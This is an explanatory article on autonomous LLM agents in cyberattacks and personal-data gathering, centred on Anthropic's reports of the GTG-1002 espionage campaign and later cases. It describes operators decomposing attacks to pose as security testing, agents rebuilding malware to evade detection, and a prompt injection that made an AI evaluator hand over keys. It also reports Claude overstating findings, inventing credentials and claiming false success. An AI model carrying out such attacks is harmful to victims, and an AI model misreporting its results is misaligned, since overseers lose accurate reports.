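# The use of autonomous LLM agents for cyberattacks, reconnaissance and gathering personal data

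## How LLM agents work and what a cyberattack or a search for personal data involves

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can describe an action but not carry it out. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the result and choose its next step. The tools let it run commands on a computer, edit files, search the internet or operate a web browser. The best-known agents are programming assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work for hours with little supervision. People have also used agents to break into computer systems and to compile information about individuals.

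### The agent loop

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this loop. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's goal, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool request, and control returns to the user.

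Suppose a shop's software adds up orders wrongly, one of its automatic tests fails, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps that might follow. The agent runs the tests, reads the error message, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. This order isn't set in advance. If the error message points to a missing file instead of faulty arithmetic, the agent takes a different next step, and if the tests still fail at the end, it starts another round from the new error message. For longer jobs, the model can write a plan and revise it as results come in. Codex includes a tool for this.

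Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model only carries them out. This distinction matters for security because attackers have used automatic scanners and scripts for decades, but a script stops or continues regardless when it meets something its writer did not foresee, while an agent can read the unexpected error and try something else.

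The model can act on a computer only through the software around it, which can log each action, refuse it or ask a person first. When the model runs on its provider's servers, this software sends the results of each action there with the next prompt, so Anthropic or OpenAI can see some of what an agent does on other people's computers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it and run it themselves, and its developer then sees none of this.

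### What an agent framework adds

The agent framework is the software around the model that supplies it with tools, memory, permissions and a way of dividing tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI call it a "harness". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, uses the term "scaffolding". Anthropic describes Claude Code as the framework and Claude as the model inside it.

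Some tools come with the framework, and users connect others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, data and services. A program called an MCP server describes its tools to the model, runs them when the model requests it, and returns the results to the agent.

An agent's prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin points out that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to reach that limit. When the record gets too long, frameworks replace the older part with a summary. The summary can leave out detailed instructions from early in the session, so Claude Code also keeps notes in files that it loads at the start of the next session.

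Subagents help with the same problem. The main agent gives part of the job to another copy of the model, which works with its own fresh record and sends back only a summary. Several subagents can work at once, so one person can pursue many lines of enquiry.

Permissions determine what an agent may do without the user's approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and command; other modes require approval less often. A framework may also run commands in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network, but the sandbox may not cover every tool. Codex's sandbox, for example, covers its own command tool but not tools that the user connects through MCP, which must enforce their own limits. These controls mainly protect users from their own agents and do much less to protect third parties, because an attacker sets their own agent's permissions.

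### From Auto-GPT to the agents of late 2026

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on. The user typed in a role, an objective and up to five sub-goals, and the program split the work into smaller tasks and worked through them using web browsing and stored files. Auto-GPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and similar programs, including BabyAGI, appeared that spring.

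These agents did not work well. Auto-GPT lost track of what it had already done and could repeat one sub-task endlessly. It invented facts, and since it relied largely on its own feedback, early mistakes compounded. Every step also cost money. When a reporter for *Wired* set it to find a public figure's email address, it did not find the right one. One user gave a copy named ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, but it only looked up nuclear weapons and posted some disparaging tweets.

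At the end of 2024, Anthropic still warned in *Building effective agents* that errors in autonomous agents could compound, and advised extensive testing in sandboxes. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, in January 2025 and the command-line version of Codex in April. The agents of late 2026 run on far better models, which probably explains most of the difference from Auto-GPT. But the frameworks have also changed in ways that address Auto-GPT's faults. Summaries and saved notes keep an agent from losing track of its progress. A check that the agent can run itself, such as a test suite, is a more reliable guide than its own opinion, and Anthropic treats such a check as a prerequisite for unattended runs.

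People also supervise agents less closely now. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions normally start in a mode where a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Sessions can also continue on cloud machines after the user closes their laptop. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws nearly as well as the best human researchers.

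### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods named ATT&CK, which sorts them by the aim each one serves. The edition of October 2026 has 15 such aims for attacks on organisations' ordinary computer networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Six plainer stages are enough to follow most cases:

1. Choosing a target. The attacker settles on an organisation because of what it holds, or only because it looks poorly defended.
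2. Reconnaissance. The attacker collects information about the target before acting: which of its systems face the internet, what software they run, who works there.
3. First access. The attacker gets into one machine or account, perhaps with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw in software.
4. Lateral movement. From that foothold the attacker moves to other machines or accounts in the same network, often picking up more passwords on the way.
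5. Collection. The attacker finds and gathers the data worth having.
6. Exfiltration. The attacker copies the stolen data out of the victim's systems. An extortionist then sends a demand for money.

Real intrusions do not always follow this order. An attacker who has just got in knows little about the inside of the network and has to gather information again, which MITRE lists as a separate aim called discovery. The attacker's next step depends on what they find. This work suits an agent because nobody can predict the number of steps and each attempt has a clear result, such as a password being accepted or rejected.

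The stages are also useful to defenders, since blocking an attacker at any one of them can stop the attack. Computer scientists at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, proposed a "kill chain" of phases for this purpose in 2011. Critics say that its first phases happen outside the defended network, where the defender can see and do very little.

### The stages of compiling a file on a person

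A file on a person takes fewer steps, and it may not require breaking into anything.

1. Finding sources. The compiler looks for traces of the person in social media posts, public registers, news reports, photographs and sometimes leaked databases.
2. Linking accounts. The compiler decides which of these traces belong to the same person. Linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, or to another account, is deanonymisation.
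3. Checking. The compiler tests whether the links hold and whether the details are still true.
4. Using the result. A reporter writes a story, or a fraudster writes a convincing message in the name of a colleague. A stalker may turn up at the address. Publishing someone's private or identifying information without consent is doxxing.

An agent's weak point is checking its results. A programming agent can see from a failed test that its repair did not work, but an agent searching for personal data gets no error message when it links accounts that belong to different people. Two accounts with the same name, town and hobby look like a match even when they are not. The resulting file looks plausible but contains a stranger's address, so the harm falls on someone uninvolved.

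Cyberattacks and searches for personal data often overlap. An attacker doing reconnaissance on a company can compile files on employees they may want to deceive, and can use the data stolen in one intrusion to compile files on thousands of customers.

### Why both are dual-use

People also do nearly everything in these two lists lawfully as part of their jobs. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They scan, break in and move through the network much as a criminal would, then give the owner a report. Journalists work out who is behind an anonymous company or a propaganda account. Investigators trace debtors, witnesses and missing relatives. The law differs between countries, especially on what a private person may collect about another, but banning these activities outright would stop a good deal of useful work in any country.

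Guru and colleagues use "dual-use" for activities that both attackers and defenders may undertake. The two groups differ in permission and purpose, but a single step does not reveal either. A request to list the machines on a network looks the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief, and a user can falsely claim to have permission. A model that accepted all such requests would help attackers as well as defenders, but refusing them all would mostly turn away people with good reasons for asking, at least if most users are honest, as seems likely.

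### Three degrees of AI involvement

News reports describe very different attacks as "AI-powered". It helps to sort them by who chooses the next step and who carries it out.

- Advice: a person asks questions, the model answers, and the person does the work. An ordinary chatbot is enough for this.
- Directed execution: a person chooses each step and an agent carries it out, after which the person looks at the result and gives the next instruction.
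- Unattended operation: a person sets the goal, and the agent both chooses and carries out a whole sequence of steps. The person may come back to approve a few decisions.

Guru and colleagues describe unattended operation when they write that the attackers in one campaign used Claude Code "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator". MITRE, which dates that campaign to September 2025, likewise describes minimal human involvement. The degrees of autonomy listed above are not always distinct in practice. Someone who approves every request without reading it directs the agent only nominally. A single attack can also combine several degrees, for example when an agent does the reconnaissance unattended and a person takes over after the break-in.

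The AI's degree of involvement in an attack is separate from uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. An expert who leaves an agent running overnight may save a few days of routine work, while one good piece of advice may get a beginner past an obstacle that would otherwise have ended the attempt.

It is also separate from the stage of the attack. ATT&CK classifies what an attacker does, and in June 2026 Guru and colleagues complained that it had no entries for an AI that strings the stages together by itself. MITRE's October edition of ATT&CK added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

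### Kinds of evidence

Most of what the public knows about real misuse comes from the companies that provide the models. They can read the prompts and tool results, so they often know what the user asked for and how much the agent did alone. But they see only the traffic between the user and the model. If someone has a model write malicious code and then deploys it from another machine, the provider may never learn whether it worked. Providers also can't see what people do with a rival's model or an open-weight one, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not store their data.

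Providers also report only some of the misuse they detect. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned, choosing those with records detailed enough to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk they found. Outsiders can seldom check such reports because the underlying conversations are private. Providers also have commercial reasons to appear vigilant, and perhaps to make their models appear powerful.

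Incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in after a break-in, work from the victim's logs and whatever the attacker left behind. They can often establish which machines the attacker reached and what data was taken. They have trouble telling whether an AI agent was involved, because a command looks much the same in a log whether a person or an agent issued it. Great speed or oddly thorough comments in the code may suggest an agent, but they do not prove it. Responders also work only on intrusions that somebody noticed, and their clients often prefer to keep the findings confidential. The evidence in a case is much stronger when the AI provider's records agree with the victim's.

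Researchers running an experiment know the right answer in advance, so they can count an agent's failures as well as its successes. They can test the agent in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks, or ask it to identify people whose identity they already know. Measuring uplift requires comparing the same task with and without AI under controlled conditions, which only an experiment can do. But a simulated network may have no defenders watching it, and nobody attacking it risks arrest. Experiments show what an agent can do under given conditions, not how often people use agents this way. Experimental results also become outdated quickly, because the model tested may be several versions old by the time the paper appears.

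Compiling a file on a person leaves the least evidence of any of these activities. Someone can do it from public pages without accessing any system the target owns, so there may be no break-in to investigate and no logs to check. The target usually finds out when somebody uses the file, if at all, and any details that become public then come from court papers and journalists.

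## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on some Claude accounts. It concluded that a group of spies was using Claude Code to break into the networks of companies and governments. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and wrote that the Chinese state sponsored it. The main account of the case is Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025.

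The group targeted roughly 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. It called the campaign the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. Most of the attention and much of the doubt focused on that claim.

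### Detection and attribution

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified about the campaign under oath before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 17 December 2025. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. An automated check raised the alarm, and staff investigated. Over the next ten days they mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, although some members of Congress spoke of an attack on the United States.

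Anthropic's report gave no grounds for blaming China, but Jacob Klein, the head of the company's threat intelligence team, gave some in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they kept Chinese lunch breaks.

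Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share China's time zone and an impostor could keep the same schedule. Overlapping infrastructure is stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it, and Klein said some of the evidence had to stay private. MITRE is a little more cautious than Anthropic, and its catalogue entry on the campaign describes a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

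### What the agent did and what people decided

The group built an attack framework (an agent framework for penetration testing or intrusion) on Claude Code and used MCP servers to connect the model to security tools. Subagents handled separate jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, while the framework kept track of each attack and combined results from many sessions. The operators split the work into small tasks and presented it as legitimate security testing.

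Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

1. Choosing targets. People did nearly all of this. They entered the name of an organisation, and the framework set Claude to work on several targets in parallel.
2. Reconnaissance. Claude catalogued the targets' systems and looked for weak points with almost no guidance. In one of the successful intrusions it also mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems. A person reviewed the findings before the attack went further.
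3. Finding and testing flaws. Claude looked for a flaw, wrote an exploit for it, tested whether the exploit would work and wrote up the results. A person then approved its use to get in.
4. Passwords and lateral movement. Claude collected login details inside the network, worked out which systems each one opened and moved on to those systems. People reviewed the stolen login details and authorised access to especially sensitive systems.
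5. Collection. Claude searched databases, extracted their contents and sorted the material by its value as intelligence. Anthropic found the most autonomy here. People approved the final selection for exfiltration.
6. Documentation. Claude kept files on what it had found, stolen and done, with no human help. These let a different operator take over or resume after a break. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams, which would stay in the networks for longer.

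People decided whom to attack, whether to break in and what to take, but some of their approvals came late. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude had done most of the damage before anyone reviewed its work. It had downloaded the data and created a hidden account for later access, though the operator could still decide what to do with the data.

### What the 80 to 90% figure might measure

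Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It cited the volume and pace of the requests as evidence but gave no formula for the percentages.

At the campaign's peak, the framework made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in a shorter announcement with the same title as the report, but corrected this the next day. No person could have typed requests that quickly, but an ordinary script can send several per second, so the pace shows only that the operation was automatic, not how much the model decided. Anthropic also noted that far more data went into the model than text came out, a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material and not just writing explanations for a human reader. This is better evidence of what the model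 did, though outsiders can't check it.

The report includes two worked examples with times for the agent and for the person supervising it. The last two columns below are calculated from those times.

| Example | Agent's work | Human review | Human share of the time | Human share of the listed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3.2 to 4.0% | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
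| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4.0 to 5.3% | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The shares of time come from pairing the shortest run with the shortest review and the longest run with the longest review. In the first example, that is 2 minutes out of 62, or 10 out of 250. The resulting shares are roughly 3 to 5%, well below the stated 10 to 20%. Pairing the longest review with the shortest run would raise the share to 14% in both examples, but nothing in the report suggests that this was typical.

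"Effort" may therefore refer to the share of tasks rather than time. In his written testimony, Graham said that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the tasks, and that in the rest people reviewed its output and directed it. Counting the steps listed in the two examples gives human shares of 12.5% and 18%, both within Anthropic's range. This could be a coincidence, because the count depends on how finely the examples divide the work, but it fits Graham's wording better than the times do.

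The figure could also describe the labour that Claude replaced. Graham said at the hearing that the group had automated 80 to 90% of the work that people previously had to do, and gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. One person out of eleven is 9%, close to the lower end of the share Anthropic attributed to humans. But this reading relies on a guess about how long skilled hackers would have needed for the same work, and Anthropic has not published a comparison.

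None of these measures seems to include building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this and that it was the hardest part of the operation. Weeks of programming would add little work per target if the group reused the framework against 30 organisations, but would far outweigh a few minutes of review if it attacked only one.

It is also unclear how much of the automated work Claude did. Anthropic described Claude in one paragraph of its report as the system that broke each attack into tasks, but in the next as carrying out specific actions while the framework's "orchestration logic" moved the attack from phase to phase. If ordinary code chose the next phase, part of the operation was closer to a workflow than to an agent.

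A percentage of effort is also a poor measure of who was in control. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. These took little time, but any of them could stop an attack. On the scale of advice, directed execution and unattended operation, the campaign was mostly unattended within each phase, and a person decided whether to begin the next.

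### Invented credentials and ordinary tools

Anthropic wrote that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham told Congress that Claude had also reported success when it had failed.

Intrusion suits an agent because the results are clear, but this helps only if the agent actually tries each password and correctly reports whether it worked. An operator can detect an invented password in seconds by trying it. Checking whether a supposedly secret document is already on the internet takes longer and requires some knowledge of the subject.

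Anthropic wrote that the group had to validate every result carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the times in its own examples, because nobody can carefully check up to four hours of an agent's work in ten minutes. The operators may have done more checking than the examples show, or they may have let many errors through.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that false results may also help explain why most of the attacks failed. But the targets may simply have had good defences. It is hard to say whether a few successes is a poor result without knowing how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations. All of this concerns the models available in September 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

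The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote its own code mainly to connect these tools to Claude. Graham said that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups might now be able to carry out large attacks. The availability of the tools supports this conclusion, but the framework is hard to build, which weakens it at least until someone shares a working one.

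*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that such operations exploit existing gaps, like unpatched systems and default passwords, and do not make good security obsolete. It also notes that the impact of the GTG-1002 campaign is unknown.

### The extortion case of summer 2025

Anthropic compared the campaign with a case it had identified in June 2025 and made public that August under the name "vibe hacking". That attacker also used Claude Code, but to steal data and demand money for it. According to *FragBench* (2026), which lists the case as GTG-2002 in a table of reported incidents, the attacker used AI to set a ransom of more than $500,000.

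By Anthropic's account, the extortionist in the earlier case began with access to the victims' networks through compromised VPNs, the connections that employees use to reach an office network from outside. A person then directed Claude from step to step. GTG-1002 had Claude find a way in. Its operators stepped in much less often, even though the campaign was larger, and let Claude work through a whole phase before reviewing the results.

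The comparison supports Anthropic's view that attackers handed more work to agents during 2025. But two cases are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the same company selected and described both. The extortionist could demand large sums while staying closely involved, so the money at stake depended little on the agent's autonomy.

### Why security researchers doubted the report

The most common complaint was that the report lacked evidence. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic's report had none. Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that other organisations therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques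 were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist in offensive security who writes as "djnn" objected that readers could verify very little and could not confirm which tools the group used or what it stole.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the public. This answers the charge that Anthropic left every defender without help. However, private sharing doesn't help organisations outside those agreements or let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

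Others questioned the autonomy figure. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable the output was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science, in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, that the campaign looked like a hybrid in which an AI did the work and people supervised the critical decisions. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the autonomy was probably overstated but found many of the details plausible, including the hallucinations and the low success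 rate.

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks trivial but found it alarming that the AI largely coordinated them itself.

Anthropic's staff described the campaign's autonomy more carefully than the report's boldest sentences did. Klein said that Claude did not move from reconnaissance to penetration testing until a person had reviewed its findings, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The report also describes such reviews, but a reader of its executive summary could easily miss them. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the milder description "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline, which is probably the fairest short summary of what Anthropic has documented.

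Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling the report a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws. Another researcher then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both a flaw and its fix.

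Anthropic has something to gain from the report. Graham cited the case before Congress to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, saying that Anthropic could catch the spies only because they had to use an American model. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it had released open-weight models. Anthropic's motive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the report is false. Parts of the report are also awkward for Anthropic, whose product helped spies break into several organisations and misreported the results to them.

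Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when they could use a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. That fits poorly with Graham's testimony that the group went to great lengths to hide its work from Anthropic. Graham said the hackers chose Claude simply because it was better than what they had at home.

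### Corroboration since November 2025

MITRE has added the case to ATT&CK as the Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign, matching the group's actions to the catalogue's standard techniques. This mapping supplies one thing that djnn had found missing. However, every technique in the entry is based on one source, almost certainly Anthropic's report, so the entry does not independently confirm the account. Graham's sworn testimony adds detail, but it also comes from within the company and is not independent confirmation either.

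Other cases make the account more plausible. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that another suspected Chinese group was using LLMs in its operations. According to The Stack, Volexity published indicators of compromise and based its judgement partly on the group's pace and its nonsensical decisions. Earlier that year, researchers at New York University had also built a similar framework and used a version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which the attacker locks a victim's files and demands payment.

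SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes the closest parallel to this campaign. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attack scripts, source code stolen from victims and the operators' logs. The attackers had used Claude Code together with a Chinese model from DeepSeek against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan and against financial firms on several continents.

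This evidence came from the attackers' machines, not from an AI provider. It weakens the objection that Chinese hackers would have no reason to use Claude, since these attackers used it even though they had a Chinese model available. But the reported uses, such as reworking exploits and producing deceptive web pages, do not show the degree of autonomy that Anthropic described, and nothing links this campaign to GTG-1002.

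Anthropic has since become more open about its evidence. Its September 2026 threat report included indicators of compromise, which security experts largely applauded, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). But the report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it leaves out the GTG-1002 campaign.

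## Espionage, extortion and exploit research with Claude agents, December 2025 to August 2026

The GTG-1002 campaign was a single case with little public evidence behind it. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has caught misusing AI. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides a fuller set of cases. Four of the cyber operations it describes differ enough in purpose and method to be worth comparing.

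| Group | Operators | Goal | Organisations targeted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state spies | Military and diplomatic intelligence | More than 20 | Several days to analyse a stolen drone vision system |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Extortion and sale of stolen data | No total published | About 3 hours from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems |
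| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha | Intelligence and new exploits | About 50 | One month for more than a dozen possible zero-days |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Money, then an unreleased Claude model | Hotel and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 4 days for the 30 AI companies |

Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are not typical. Martin points out that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. The cases show what some attackers have managed to do with agents, but not how often attackers use them, and they reflect only what one provider could see. But David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, noted in a post quoted by Martin that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them.

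The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may well have helped, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. These operations are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with Anthropic's best models.

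### Russian espionage and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

GTG-20006 mostly targeted Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, along with companies that supply military drones. The total of "more than 20" targets is probably an undercount, since the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone vision system. Analysing that software revealed the system's components, its suppliers and an unannounced product. The group also took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

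Agents set up websites for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The agents also carried out parts of the intrusions and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed the access the group had stolen and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

The group also used agents to maintain its malware. They checked whether security products had begun to recognise it and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Normally, a defender who learns to detect a hacking tool forces the attacker to spend time on a new one. Anthropic argues that automation shifts this burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". That qualification is justified, because Anthropic does not say how long a rebuild took or how much longer the group stayed hidden as a result. The argument also applies mainly to detection that recognises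 known files. A security product that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading saved passwords, may still detect the rebuilt version.

Anthropic's account of the human role is not entirely consistent. It writes in one passage that the operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind the automated work, and in another that a person made each targeting decision and directed the agent through the victims' networks. Both could be true if the group let agents run its infrastructure but supervised the break-ins itself.

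This is the case with the best outside confirmation. Anthropic wrote that the group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then redirected guests to servers it controlled. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published in July 2026, had already described these attacks. Microsoft had observed them since early May and attributed them to part of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers got into the networks, but it suspected that they had access to a shared service because many sites had similar equipment. Anthropic's later finding about the Wi-Fi companies fits that suspicion well.

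Microsoft's report is strong evidence that the attacks happened, but weaker evidence of what AI did in them. Microsoft wrote that the group used AI to support "a significant portion of these operations" but didn't name a model or say how much the AI did on its own. One clue was a password-stealing program whose full, consistent code comments suggested that AI might have helped write it. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its conclusions about AI may rest partly on those companies' records.

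There is some disagreement about which Russian agency was responsible. According to The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says*, ReliaQuest, the security firm that first disclosed the hotel attacks, thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a Russian military intelligence group.

### Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each with its own tools. Most of their intrusions began with stolen login details. One French-speaking operator collected these by automatically searching 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The operator also built a shop for stolen payment cards on a web domain that imitated the French national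 police.

Some affiliates attacked companies that supply software over the internet, because breaking into one supplier can expose the data of all its customers. After one such breach, they extracted data from about 200 customer organisations. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of session tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password, from more than 40 corporate networks. This took about 34 hours, and agents "performed nearly all of the work", according to Anthropic. A breach of another supplier exposed data from thousands of organisations.

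An ordinary script can copy tokens in bulk, so the 34 hours are weak evidence of what the agents contributed. Another of the affiliates' intrusions is better evidence. It took about three hours to get from the use of a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems. This required exploring an unfamiliar network and choosing each step based on what the last one revealed. A skilled person might have done it as quickly, though, and Anthropic does not compare the agents' speed with a person's.

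The operators typically gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving a certain kind of data with a stolen password, and let it keep working until it succeeded. The operators often didn't understand the victim's systems. People still decided whether to use the results for extortion, sell them or do both. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted.

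The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the victim to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but they may not have copied them all. They also claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which Anthropic reports without confirming.

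### Exploit research in Changsha

Anthropic identified two of the several operators in GTG-10007 as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Some accounts make the operation sound like the work of these two students alone. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, refers to two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated "exploit foundry". Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that the material it gathered matched state intelligence priorities, but does not say that the Chinese state directed it.

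The group had agents search for flaws in security software and in the devices that connect and protect networks. The agents suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits for them and tested the exploits on copies of the products in the group's lab. Much of this work continued while the operators were away. It produced several confirmed zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor and so unpatched) in a major product designed to detect intruders, and working exploits for several families of network devices.

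Testing on a real copy of the product makes these results more credible than many of Claude's findings in the GTG-1002 campaign, where Claude sometimes invented findings. The widely reported figure of more than a dozen zero-days in one month is less well supported, because Anthropic called them "possible" findings and did not say how many worked.

Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including documents from American military and government websites. Other agents surveyed the networks of foreign governments and found new targets for the next round. People mainly developed these systems and read their output. They became more directly involved once there was a way into a network, though the agent still did much of the searching inside it.

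The group extracted hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company and gained access to a retailer's live systems. It also stole names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. That last theft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the hands-on intrusions were only against victims in China. Agents may have retrieved the records without much human involvement, but Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy.

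Anthropic saw the group try exploits against several governments' network devices, but did not attribute any of the thefts to a zero-day. The exploit research is therefore mostly a future danger, because the group might use its collection or pass it on.

### From hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 first attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million from either the victim or buyers. It then began targeting the AI industry.

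Its first success there was against an AI vendor that used an automated system to evaluate submitted material. The attacker hid instructions in that material, and the system followed them and handed over the login details it held. This technique, called prompt injection, works because models have difficulty telling their owner's instructions from text they have been given to read. The stolen details included the vendor's keys for several AI providers' models. The attacker immediately began using these keys to continue attacking the vendor and to attack others.

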